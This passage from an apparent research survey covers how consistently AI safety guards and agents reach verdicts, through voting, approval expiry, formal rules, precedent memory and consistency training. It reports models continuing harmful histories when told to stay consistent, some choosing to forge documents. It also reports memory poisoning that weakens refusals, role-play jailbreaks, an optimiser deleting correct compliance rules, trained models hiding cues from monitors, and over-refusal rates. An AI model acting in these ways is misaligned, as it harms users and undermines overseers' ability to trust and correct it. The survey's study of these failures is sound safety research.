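| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
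| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Repeated voting helps least near the boundary, where verdicts flip most. If each vote is no better than a coin toss, the majority is no better either. If the guard is wrong more often than not, adding votes makes its verdict slightly steadier but also more often wrong.

Shared errors limit the benefit further. Suppose a guard misses 20% of dangerous actions, half of them because it misjudges the same actions every time. Taking the majority of five votes can correct only the other half, so the miss rate falls to 11%, rather than the 5.8% expected if all errors were independent. Votes from different models may share fewer errors than repeated votes from one model. In Ren and Chandra's test on video questions, other models' answers were far more useful for detecting errors than the same model's answers to altered frames.

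Instead of following the majority, an operator could release an action only if all five votes approve it. If errors are independent, this would cut the share of dangerous actions that get through from 20% with a single vote to 0.03%. But if each vote wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, the guard would block 23% of them.

Extra votes take time. The guard trained in *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) takes 1.57 seconds to review an agent's action, while the agent in the paper's test took 3.75 seconds to produce each step. Five votes cast one after another would take 7.85 seconds, about twice as long as the agent's own work. Stopping once three votes agree gives the same verdict and, if each vote is wrong 20% of the time, needs an average of 3.6 votes, which would take about 5.7 seconds. Running the votes in parallel saves time but not computation. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B took 0.15 seconds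 per action on the same hardware, so five votes would take 0.75 seconds, but it doesn't give a reason for its verdict.

### Asking a person or stopping

A guard can have a third option for uncertain cases, so that it doesn't have to give a verdict on every one. Safety Sentry can execute an action, refuse it, or ask the user. It refuses whenever refusal is its most likely answer. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". It executes the action if the result reaches a threshold and asks the user if it doesn't.

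For example, if the probabilities are 60% for executing, 30% for asking and 10% for refusing, the share is 60/90, or 67%. The guard would execute the action at a threshold of 0.65 but ask at 0.68. An operator can raise the threshold where mistakes are serious. The threshold that gave the fewest errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support system.

Chen, Hu and Wang trained the guard on records of agents using real business software that the researchers hosted themselves. Two language models labelled each action as one to execute, ask about or refuse, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. On 1,436 test records, the guard chose the right response 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the commercial models. The guard asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0%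 of those it should have asked about. Claude's rates were 13.5% and 14.8%.

Much of that advantage came from training on similar examples, which the commercial models lacked. On an email service left out of the training data, the guard's accuracy was 85.4% and Claude's was 80.8%. The guard also asked unnecessarily before 16.5% of the actions it should have executed, so a safe 20-step task would prompt roughly three unnecessary questions. People who are asked too often may start approving actions without reading the questions.

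Adding a third verdict, asking a person, replaces the one noisy boundary between executing and refusing with two, and a case can flip across either. A flip between executing and asking usually matters less than one between executing and refusing, because a person still decides whenever the verdict is to ask. The agent also has to hold its position while it waits for a reply, which is safe for a robot beside a table but not for a car halfway across a junction. Chen, Hu and Wang measured the guard's accuracy, not whether it gives the same answer when given the same action again.

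Another option is to let the agent abandon the task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, where the instructions were vague and the possible consequences serious. One version of the prompt told the agent it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17.

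| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

Most of the open models rarely quit and became only slightly safer. The small average loss of helpfulness also depends on the test. The tasks were chosen to be risky, and most models scored only around 1 out of 3 for helpfulness on them to begin with. The results therefore don't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

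Quitting ends flicker, because an agent that has stopped cannot change its verdict at the next step. The timing therefore matters, since quitting halfway through a task can do harm, as in the earlier example of the database password.

### Approvals that go out of date

The main objection to all these methods is that the situation may change while an old verdict still applies or a new one is pending. A guard could then be steady and accurate whenever it checks an action, yet still let the agent act on an outdated verdict.

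Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (August 2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated systems. One was a wireless sensor network, and the others managed cloud computing, repaired an online marketplace, switched between image-recognition models, and assigned jobs to servers. Each had a fixed rule for whether an action was acceptable. In the sensor network, for instance, no more than 10% of data packets could be lost.

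The researchers recorded each system as it ran and applied the rule to the same action twice, first in the state where the system proposed it and then eight steps later. If a system takes a step every quarter of a second, eight steps is a two-second delay. They counted the delay from the observation because the situation can start to change before the guard begins its check.

Over eight steps, the rule's verdict changed for 5.3% of actions in the job system and 48.4% in the sensor network. A faster guard would help some systems more than others. In the marketplace, 16.5% of verdicts changed after one step and 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network and the cloud system, about 48% had already changed after one step, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were decided by a coin toss.

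These figures include changes in both directions. The more dangerous ones are approvals that expire, meaning that an action was acceptable at the check but not when the system used it. To prevent them, Shraga and colleagues estimate a validity horizon for each approval:

validity horizon = margin / recent volatility

The margin is the distance between the measured quantity and its limit, and the volatility is the average amount that quantity has recently moved per step. If packet loss is 6% and the limit is 10%, the margin is 4 percentage points. If packet loss has been moving by about 1 point per step, the approval lasts for 4 divided by 1, or four steps. Once the approval expires, the system must use a fallback action instead. A cap limits how long any approval can last, and the volatility has a minimum value so that a briefly steady measurement doesn't produce an endless approval.

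The table shows the share of initially correct approvals that had expired after eight steps, among those that each method let through.

| Simulated system | No expiry check | Margin only | Volatility only | Margin and volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Marketplace | 13.8% | 0% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Image recognition | 6.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
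| Job assignment | 3.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The combined method cut the range of expiry rates from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%, and using the margin alone cut the rate to zero everywhere. But a guard can get a low expiry rate by rejecting most approvals, since the rate covers only those it lets through. The harm from the extra rejections therefore matters as much as the expiry rate.

Shraga and colleagues measured that loss of performance only in the sensor network, using the system's average reward (a score for how well it ran). The reward was −960 both without an expiry check and with the combined method. It fell to −1,050 with the margin alone and to −1,200 with a fixed deadline for every approval. In that system, the combined method prevented expired approvals with no measured loss of reward, but results could differ in the other four. The result also depends on the fallback action, and the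 researchers warn that doing nothing or holding the previous action is not automatically safe.

The horizon can also fail when conditions change suddenly, because the latest change has a weight of only 10% in the volatility estimate. If packet loss had been moving by 0.01 per step and then jumped by 0.05, the estimate would rise only to 0.014. With a margin of 0.04 left after the jump, the approval would still count as valid for two steps, although another jump of the same size would push packet loss past the limit in one.

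In the main experiment, the fixed rule supplied every approval instead of a language model, so all of them were correct at first. In a separate test on the sensor network, the researchers replayed approvals from four language models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Depending on the model, 11.5% to 36.8% of the approvals were invalid eight steps later, but these figures include approvals that were wrong from the start. The researchers have not tested the validity horizon on approvals from a language model. Many agents would also lack a suitable quantity to measure, since a decision to send an email, for example, has no equivalent of packet loss.

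An expiry check limits how long an approval lasts, and hysteresis keeps a block in place longer, so the two work well together on tasks that are safe to stop. When stopping is dangerous, a stale block can do as much harm as a stale approval, but the expiry check applies only to approvals.

When there is no measurable margin, an agent could have the guard check the action again just before carrying it out. This shortens the time in which an approval can go stale, but it also adds another chance for the verdict to change. If the guard approves a safe action 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the action passes both checks only about 90% of the time. A dangerous action that the guard wrongly allows 5% of the time would pass both in 0.25% of cases, or more often if the two checks tend to make the same errors.

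## Does it help to fix the rules once or to remember earlier rulings?

A system could keep its interpretation of the rule, its past rulings on similar cases, or a record of its actions so far in the task, rather than judge every action from scratch. Keeping the interpretation has the best support, although any mistake in it then affects every step. Past rulings make some models more consistent but can also mislead them. Relying on past actions is the riskiest option. In one test, telling leading models to stay consistent with a harmful history raised their rate of unsafe choices from 0% to over 90%.

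### Translating a rule once

Rewriting an ambiguous rule narrows its meaning, but a model still has to interpret the new wording at every step. A formal specification removes much of that work because a model translates the instruction into a formula once, and ordinary software checks the formula for the rest of the task.

Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, did this for robot arms. A VLM translates the instruction into Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Suppose a robot must put a cup on a shelf within 30 seconds and stay at least 10 centimetres from a candle. If d is the distance to the candle in centimetres, the specification is:

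G[0,30] (d ≥ 10) ∧ F[0,30] (cup on shelf)

G means "always", F means "at some point", and ∧ means "and". The software splits the task into stages, such as picking up the cup and placing it, and attaches the candle rule to every stage, so the rule still applies when the robot moves from one stage to the next.

The formula also gives a margin, which logicians call robustness. For the candle rule, it is the smallest value of d − 10 over the period. If the arm is 30, 18 and then 13 centimetres from the candle, the robustness is 3. A negative value would mean the arm had broken the rule. The controller chooses movements that keep robustness high. If robustness falls too low, the VLM makes a new plan using the existing specification and a record of what went wrong.

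Torshizi and colleagues tested the system on 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements about space, order or timing. They compared it with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, and with VLM-MPC-Cost, a version of their system in which the VLM writes a numerical penalty instead of a logical formula.

| System | Completed the task | Broke a requirement | Completed the task and broke none |
|---|---|---|---|
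| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |
| VLM-MPC-Cost | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |

Much of STeP's lead comes from completing more tasks. Of the tasks each system completed, STeP met every requirement in about 91%, VLM-MPC-Cost in a little under three-quarters, and SmolVLA in 40%. The simulator also gave STeP the exact positions of objects, so it made no perception errors. On a real robot arm that relied on a camera, STeP still did better than VLM-MPC-Cost on all four task types, by up to 45 percentage points. These tests measured whether the robot kept the rules, not how often its verdicts flipped.

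Software agents can use the same approach. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates prompts and policy documents into Cedar, a language for writing permissions. A separate program then uses these rules to allow or block each action. It always returns the same verdict for the same rules, action and facts, but the facts may come from an unreliable sensor or model. Its verdicts can therefore still flip when a sensor is noisy, as in the first section's robot arm example.

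### When the translation is wrong

Suppose a model misreads a rule 10% of the time. If it reads the rule afresh at each of 20 steps and its errors are independent, it makes an average of two mistakes per task, and 88% of tasks contain at least one. If it reads the rule once and keeps that reading, the average is still two, but it makes no mistakes in 90% of tasks and errs at every step in the other 10%.

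The fixed reading is better when a single wrong step, such as deleting a file, can do serious harm. It is also easier to check, because a person can inspect one formula before the task starts instead of 20 judgments while it runs. Without that inspection, a mistranslation could go unnoticed in every task that reuses the formula.

Mistranslations are common enough to make inspection necessary. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), over 90% of the formulas that language models write are grammatically valid, but no study reports an error rate below 10% for their meaning in open-ended tasks. In an aerospace example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a requirement stated how a navigation system should calculate an angle if two sensor modules were in use. GPT-4o's formula listed the conditions but left out the "if … then" that linked them to the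 calculation, and GPT-4o based later versions of the formula on the faulty one.

Retrying corrects some errors but not all. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements correctly within a few attempts but kept failing on two.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends two checks before a policy translated into formal rules takes effect. Coverage means that every requirement in the original text has a matching formal rule, and faithfulness means that every formal rule has a basis in the text. Suppose a company forbids agents to send customer files outside the company unless a manager approves. A translation that omits the exception fails the coverage check, and one that also bans internal sharing fails the faithfulness check. Neither check can detect a condition that the company forgot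 to write down.

### Rules in a library and on a map

An action that is acceptable in a private folder may need approval in a shared one, so a single policy rarely suits every task. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to choose from a library of written policies. The guard reads a short description of each policy, selects up to five, reads those in full, and judges the record of an agent's task.

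The policies stay the same, but the guard chooses among them each time, so it could select different policies for two near-identical tasks and give different verdicts. As the library grew from 10 policies to 50, the share of cases in which the guard selected the right policy fell from about 99.4% to 97.1%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the guard on 7,369 records from six benchmarks. They measured its F1 score for unsafe records, which combines the share of unsafe records that a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The guard averaged 88.2, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the other models. Most of the improvement over the original small model, which scored 58.5, came from training on similar data. A version trained without policy selection scored 85.8, so policy selection added only about 2.4 points.

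The training also seems to have improved the guard's choice of policies, since the share of cases in which its selection included the right one rose from about 94% to 98.5%. But it also selected more policies on average (3.2, up from 1.9), which made it easier to include the right one.

A robot can also keep a rule by marking it on a map. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that accepts spoken restrictions, such as a request to avoid an area behind caution tape. A vision model finds the area in the camera image, and the software adds it to the robot's map as a no-go area. A safety controller then steers the robot away when its planned route would take it too close.

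The robot can stay out of the area without recognising the tape again, so a blurred image does not lift the restriction. In two simulated homes and a test with a real robot, only the version with both spoken restrictions and the safety controller avoided the forbidden areas as well as physical obstacles.

However, the update rule only adds areas to the map, so a spill would stay marked as a no-go area indefinitely, even after someone mopped it up. False detections would accumulate too. If the vision model wrongly marked an area in one frame out of 1,000, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false no-go area after 1,000 frames would be 63%.

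Vague wording can make the restricted area too large. In a simulated home gym, a request to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the correct size. When the request mentioned an "exercise station" instead, the area was about four times the correct size and covered most of the room.

### Following past rulings

Courts have long used precedent to give cases the same result when the relevant facts are the same. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) summarises formal models of precedent, in which a past decision also binds later cases that are at least as strong for the side that won.

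For example, if a shop refunded a customer who returned a faulty kettle after 25 days, it should also refund one who returned the same kettle after 20 days. But if the second customer had dropped the kettle, the shop could distinguish the two cases and refuse. Someone who applies a precedent therefore needs to know the reason for the earlier decision as well as its outcome, because only the reason shows which differences matter.

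AI systems usually look for past cases by similarity, often with the kind of encoder that researchers use to check paraphrases. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), for instance, a model that moderates messages receives the five most similar past messages and the decision on each. But two messages can be worded similarly and still differ in the fact that decided the earlier case.

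Yao and colleagues tested how past cases affect a model's decision. They wrote 65 borderline requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits under nine public policies, and showed models three near-copies of each request with recorded decisions. In one request, the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a refund in three of six trials when it saw no past cases. When it saw three weaker claims marked "deny", it never approved. When the same three claims were marked "approve", it approved all six times. In both tests, the model gave the same verdict every time it saw past cases, but the labels determined which verdict it gave.

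Across all 65 requests, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The increase was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such increase. Warning DeepSeek that recorded decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39 points to 22.

The models that ignored the labels still reacted to the facts of past cases. When Yao and colleagues removed the labels, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing claims that deserved approval than after seeing claims that deserved denial, which is the opposite of what precedent should do. A request may have looked weak beside a strong claim, or the strong claim may have drawn attention to what the request lacked.

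Even correctly labelled past cases could reduce accuracy. When Opus and Sol were given the most similar stored cases with correct labels, their agreement with a panel of human reviewers was lower than with no past cases, by about 20 points for Opus and 15 for Sol. These were refund decisions rather than safety judgments, and Yao and colleagues chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, so the effect on clear safety cases may be smaller.

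### Remembering rules and the task so far

In *SafeHarbor*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a memory that stores rules instead of past decisions. Each entry pairs a prohibition with an exemption. For example, an entry might forbid sending bulk emails to strangers but allow a company to email its own subscribers. The exemption serves the same purpose as distinguishing a case in law. Unless a request is clearly harmless, the software finds the closest entries, and a language model decides whether the prohibition or the exemption applies.

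With this memory, GPT-4o refused 93% of harmful requests, up from 58%, and 25% of harmless ones, down from 50%. GPT-5 refused 85% of harmful requests, up from 69%, but its refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 3% to 6%.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system in tests with Qwen2.5 7B. Without exemptions, needless refusals rose from 9% to 25%. Storing the rules in a flat list instead of a tree of related topics cut refusals of harmful requests from 89% to 49%. The researchers attribute the drop to less precise retrieval, which suggests that good rules help little if the system can't find the one that applies.

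Memory can also cover earlier steps in the current task. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and creates a public link. Each step may look routine, but together they expose confidential data. The paper's guard tracks the task with a fixed-length list of numbers, which a small neural network updates at each step. The guard uses this list to estimate the risk of immediate harm and the risk that harm is building up.

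The guard averages the second estimate over recent steps, so a single high score has limited influence but a series of moderately high scores adds up. It blocks an action if the immediate risk reaches one threshold, and puts the action on hold if the combined risk reaches another. It can therefore block a sudden danger before the average rises.

On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe tasks and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. The detection and false-alarm rates on this benchmark are all multiples of 1/27, so the test probably included only about 27 tasks of each kind. On AgentDojo, a benchmark the guard was not trained on, the false-alarm rate was 29.4%. On a third benchmark, removing the guard's running state raised the false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 73.7%.

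All of these results concern accuracy. Neither SafeHarbor nor DreamGuard reports how often its system changes its verdict when the same case returns. DreamGuard's procedure ends at the first hold or block, so it can't reverse that verdict later in the task, but a second run might stop at a different step or not at all.

A growing memory can create inconsistency, because two identical guards may judge the same request differently after storing different cases. To find out whether memory makes verdicts more consistent, an evaluator would have to repeat and reword the same requests, first with the memory frozen and then while it grows.

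### When memory preserves mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a wrong record can influence a new decision, which then becomes another wrong record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) adds that deleting a bad rule may not stop its effects. An agent may infer a faulty rule, act on it, and, after the rule is deleted, infer it again from the record of those actions.

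Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of memory with three models on household, shopping and science tasks. The average success rate was 53.5% when agents kept raw records of past tasks and 49.0% when they kept only the rules they had inferred. The rate was highest, at 59.9%, when agents kept the raw records and, if it seemed useful, drew guidance from them for a new task and discarded it afterward. The study measured success rather than safety, but it gives a reason to put less trust in rules that an agent inferred by itself than in rules that a person wrote or checked.

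Memory can also weaken refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), after a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B received strategies drawn from its own earlier work, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that misleading memories made agents substantially less safe, and that fixed defensive instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem.

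Any system that can rewrite the rules needs a check that does not depend on the same fallible judgment. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automated system that improved prompts for legal review. One reference answer was wrong, and the system deleted correct compliance rules to match it. In Wahi's later design, a fixed mechanical check can overrule a language model's approval, but not the other way around. Such a check would not catch every error, but it stops a persuasive argument from removing a rule the operator wants to keep.

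### Staying consistent with past actions

Telling an agent to act as it has before might stop it from changing its mind. Rodríguez Salgado (May 2026) tested the danger of such an instruction in *History Anchors*, using 17 models and 100 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, finance and academic integrity. In each scenario, the model received a history of three harmful actions and chose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. The test compared neutral instructions with the same instructions plus one sentence requiring consistency with the strategy in the history.

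| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral instructions | Unsafe choices, told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

Under neutral instructions, the leading Claude and GPT models always abandoned the harmful course of action. When they were instructed to stay consistent, they nearly always continued it or went further. After a safe history, no model given the same instruction chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. The combination of the instruction and the harmful history therefore caused the change.

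Some models acted unsafely after only a little harmful history. When one of the three earlier actions was harmful and the model had to stay consistent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview always chose an unsafe action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 44% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so at most 3% of the time. With two harmful actions, Sonnet's rate rose to 98% and GPT-5.5's to 76%.

Some choices were worse than the earlier actions. In one scenario, a graduate student had discarded inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser asked for the raw data. Thirteen models chose an unsafe action when told to stay consistent, and nine of them chose to forge a document to make the exclusions look planned.

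Rodríguez Salgado switched reasoning off where the provider allowed it, so models that reason before choosing might do better or worse. Each rate comes from a single answer per scenario, and the models chose from a list instead of carrying out actions. The exact rates are also uncertain, since Claude Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe action in 91% of scenarios in the main test but only about 70% in a second experiment that also used three harmful actions and the same instruction. Rodríguez Salgado takes the lower figure as a sign that Opus responds more gradually to a harmful history, but the conditions appear the same, so the gap might instead come from variation between runs.

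The models were following an instruction, and the results do not show that they would imitate a harmful history without one. However, a developer might add such an instruction to reduce inconsistency, and one wrong verdict early in a task could then lead to others.

A record of past actions is still useful as evidence of what has happened. IntentVLA, for instance, used recent images to continue a movement it had already begun. In a test of STeP, a robot had to close a drawer blocked by a bottle. It succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when the VLM received a record of the failed attempts, and in 4 of 20 without it. The record helped the VLM work out why the drawer would not close, rather than serving as a rule for what to do next.

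### Deciding what reopens a ruling

An agent could commit to a rule and the reason for applying it, and treat past actions only as evidence. For each ruling, it would store the rule, the facts the ruling relied on, the evidence that would reopen it, and a time for review. The agent would unblock an action when the specific reason for blocking it no longer applies, whereas a guard with hysteresis unblocks an action when its risk score falls far enough.

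Suppose an office employee tells a cleaning robot at 10:00 to avoid a coffee spill beside the printer. The robot records that it must not cross the marked area because the floor is wet. It may reopen the ruling if an employee says the floor is dry, or if two images taken a minute apart from different sides both show a dry floor. If neither happens by 10:30, it asks someone to check. A new danger can stop the robot at any time.

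| Event | Judging every image afresh | A no-go area that never expires | A ruling with stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare hides the spill in one image | May cross the wet floor | Stays out | Stays out |
| Someone mops the floor and it dries | Can cross at once | Stays out indefinitely | Can cross after two clear images |
| The "spill" is only an old stain | May keep changing its verdict | Stays out indefinitely | Asks at 10:30 |
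| The robot crossed the area at 9:58 | Ignores the earlier crossing | Ignores the earlier crossing | Ignores the earlier crossing |

Suppose the vision model misses the spill in 5% of images and its errors are independent. If the robot may cross only when both images in a pair look clear, the chance of a wrongful crossing over 20 images, taken as ten separate pairs, falls from the 64% calculated earlier to 2.5%. Once the floor is dry, if the model wrongly sees a spill in 5% of images, the robot will be cleared to cross on about 90% of pairs.

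Shared errors would weaken this protection. If glare hides the spill from both sides, the second image adds nothing, and the robot may cross the wet floor. The camera may also mistake the stain for coffee in every image, which could send the robot on a needless detour. Only the employee who checks at 10:30 can correct that error, so the wrong ruling can last until then. An earlier review would shorten the detour but interrupt people more often.

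The operator also has to decide whose report is enough to reopen a ruling. If any passer-by can declare the floor dry, a mistaken or dishonest remark can cancel the restriction, but if only one manager can do so, the robot may stay off the floor for hours after it has dried. The choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. No published study appears to have tested a complete scheme of this kind on an AI system's safety verdicts.

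The cleaning robot can safely stay out, but some actions are dangerous to interrupt. In the earlier road-crossing example, the car could have adopted a rule before setting off that let it reconsider freely while it could still stop behind the line, and after that let it stop only for an obstacle in its path. A small change in its estimate of the other vehicle's speed would then not have made it brake halfway across. It would still have braked if a pedestrian had stepped in front of it, because the rule already included that exception.

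## Can models be trained to judge like cases alike?

Thresholds, votes and stored rules leave the model unchanged, so it may still judge two like cases differently. Consistency training changes the model so that it responds alike to inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways. In tests, it has made models much better at refusing disguised harmful requests and less likely to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. It has also made some models refuse more harmless requests, and it can spread bad judgments as well as good ones to similar cases.

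### Why ordinary training overlooks contradictions

Developers usually train a language model on one response at a time. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce an example answer to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answer and receives a reward for it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that neither method compares the answers to related prompts.

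If a grader awards 0.5 for either refusing or helping with a borderline request, a model that refuses one wording and helps with another gets the same score as a model that treats both alike. On clear cases, ordinary training indirectly discourages contradictions, because one of two opposite verdicts must be wrong and scores lower. This depends on the training data covering both wordings.

Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for agreement, φ. In the simplest version, φ is 0 when the answers to related prompts agree and −1 when they conflict. If L is the usual objective, training then maximises:

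L + λ × (average of φ)

The weight λ sets how much agreement matters. If L is the share of correct verdicts and λ is 0.5, a model that is right 90% of the time but contradicts itself on 20% of pairs scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The score can also require answers to change together, for example when a new fact contradicts something the model used to accept.

Agreement alone is a poor goal, because a model that refuses every request never contradicts itself. To avoid this, Pres and colleagues recommend keeping the usual objective or limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point. In the example above, a model that refuses everything scores only 0.5 if half of the requests are harmless.

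Some rewards for agreement are given even when the output is harmful. *ACTR* (2026) describes a reward for models that reason before they answer. An LLM judge labels the reasoning and the answer separately, and the reward is 1 if both are safe or both are unsafe.

### Copying the answer to a plain prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's own answer to a plain prompt as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to several Google models. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's stated view even when it is wrong, the method works as follows:

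1. Take a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, with the options 5 and 4.
2. Write an altered version in which the user says they prefer 5.
3. Have the model answer the plain question before training starts.
4. Train the model to give that same answer to the altered question.

For harmful requests, the altered version is a jailbreak, such as a role-play in which the character never refuses. Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, so every target was a refusal.

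Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal states instead of its answers. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. ACT trains the model to produce nearly the same numbers for the altered prompt as it originally did for the plain one, by minimising:

average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers from the model in training, h₀ is the list from the model before training, and the average runs over layers and tokens. The method compares only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. In a preliminary test, the researchers copied the plain prompt's internal states into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

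The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The researchers trained separate versions of the model for sycophancy and for jailbreaks.

| Measure (test set) | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer (MMLU) | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Jailbreaks that worked (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that worked (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
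| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT and ACT had small effects on sycophancy, and ACT's could be due to chance. But Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve, and both methods raised its score from about 68% to 80%. BCT stopped nearly all ClearHarm jailbreaks, but refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from about 2% to 27%. Those requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see a lower rate of needless refusals.

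Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce the problem. This is plausible because a model trained only to refuse can do well by refusing anything with an unusual framing, without learning to ignore the framing. By contrast, a model given ordinary supervised training on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash let 11.2% of the ClearHarm jailbreaks through but still answered 87.5% of the WildJailbreak requests.

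### Correcting the model's own answers

BCT's target answers stay fixed throughout training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models tend to memorise the surface form of such examples. Their method uses two copies of the model. One copy reads the altered prompt and writes an answer. The other, which never changes, reads the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. For each token, the method calculates:

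log(probability from the copy in training) − log(probability from the frozen copy)

Training reduces the average difference between the two copies' log probabilities. If the copy in training gives the first word of a harmful reply a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the difference is log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes that word less likely. The copy in training writes new answers at every step, so the corrections apply to the mistakes it currently makes. Writing new answers takes more computation than reusing a fixed set.

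Across three open models, on-policy training reduced the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% under BCT. Han and colleagues also found that, after on-policy training, each model gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion on more than 88% of questions. Some of the remaining changes would probably occur even if the same prompt were repeated.

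On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods stopped almost every attack. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. It succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests against the undefended models, 5% on average against BCT, and close to 0% against on-policy training. (The paper's abstract instead implies a success rate of 13% against BCT.)

The researchers also report that BCT for jailbreaks reduced GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while on-policy training preserved much more of it. The drop may be due more to that one training run than to BCT, since Google models in Irpan and colleagues' tests lost at most about five percentage points on a general knowledge test after BCT.

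### When the model stops mentioning the cue

A model that reasons in writing may mention a cue in the prompt, such as the user's preferred answer, which helps anyone monitoring the model see what influenced its decision. BCT trains the model to copy a whole response to a prompt without the cue, and that response never mentions the cue. The model can therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid this concealment.

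Rate matching aligns how often a behaviour occurs and leaves the rest of the response free. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it, and a classifier marks whether each answer is the one the cue suggests. Let p be the share of such answers with the cue, and let q be the share without it. For each answer given with the cue, T is 1 if it matches the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is:

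−(p − q) × (T − p)

If the model follows the suggestion 40% of the time with the cue and picks the same option 5% of the time without it, p − q is 0.35. An answer that follows the suggestion gets a reward of −0.21, and any other answer gets +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the two rates converge, and it doesn't depend directly on what the model writes in its reasoning.

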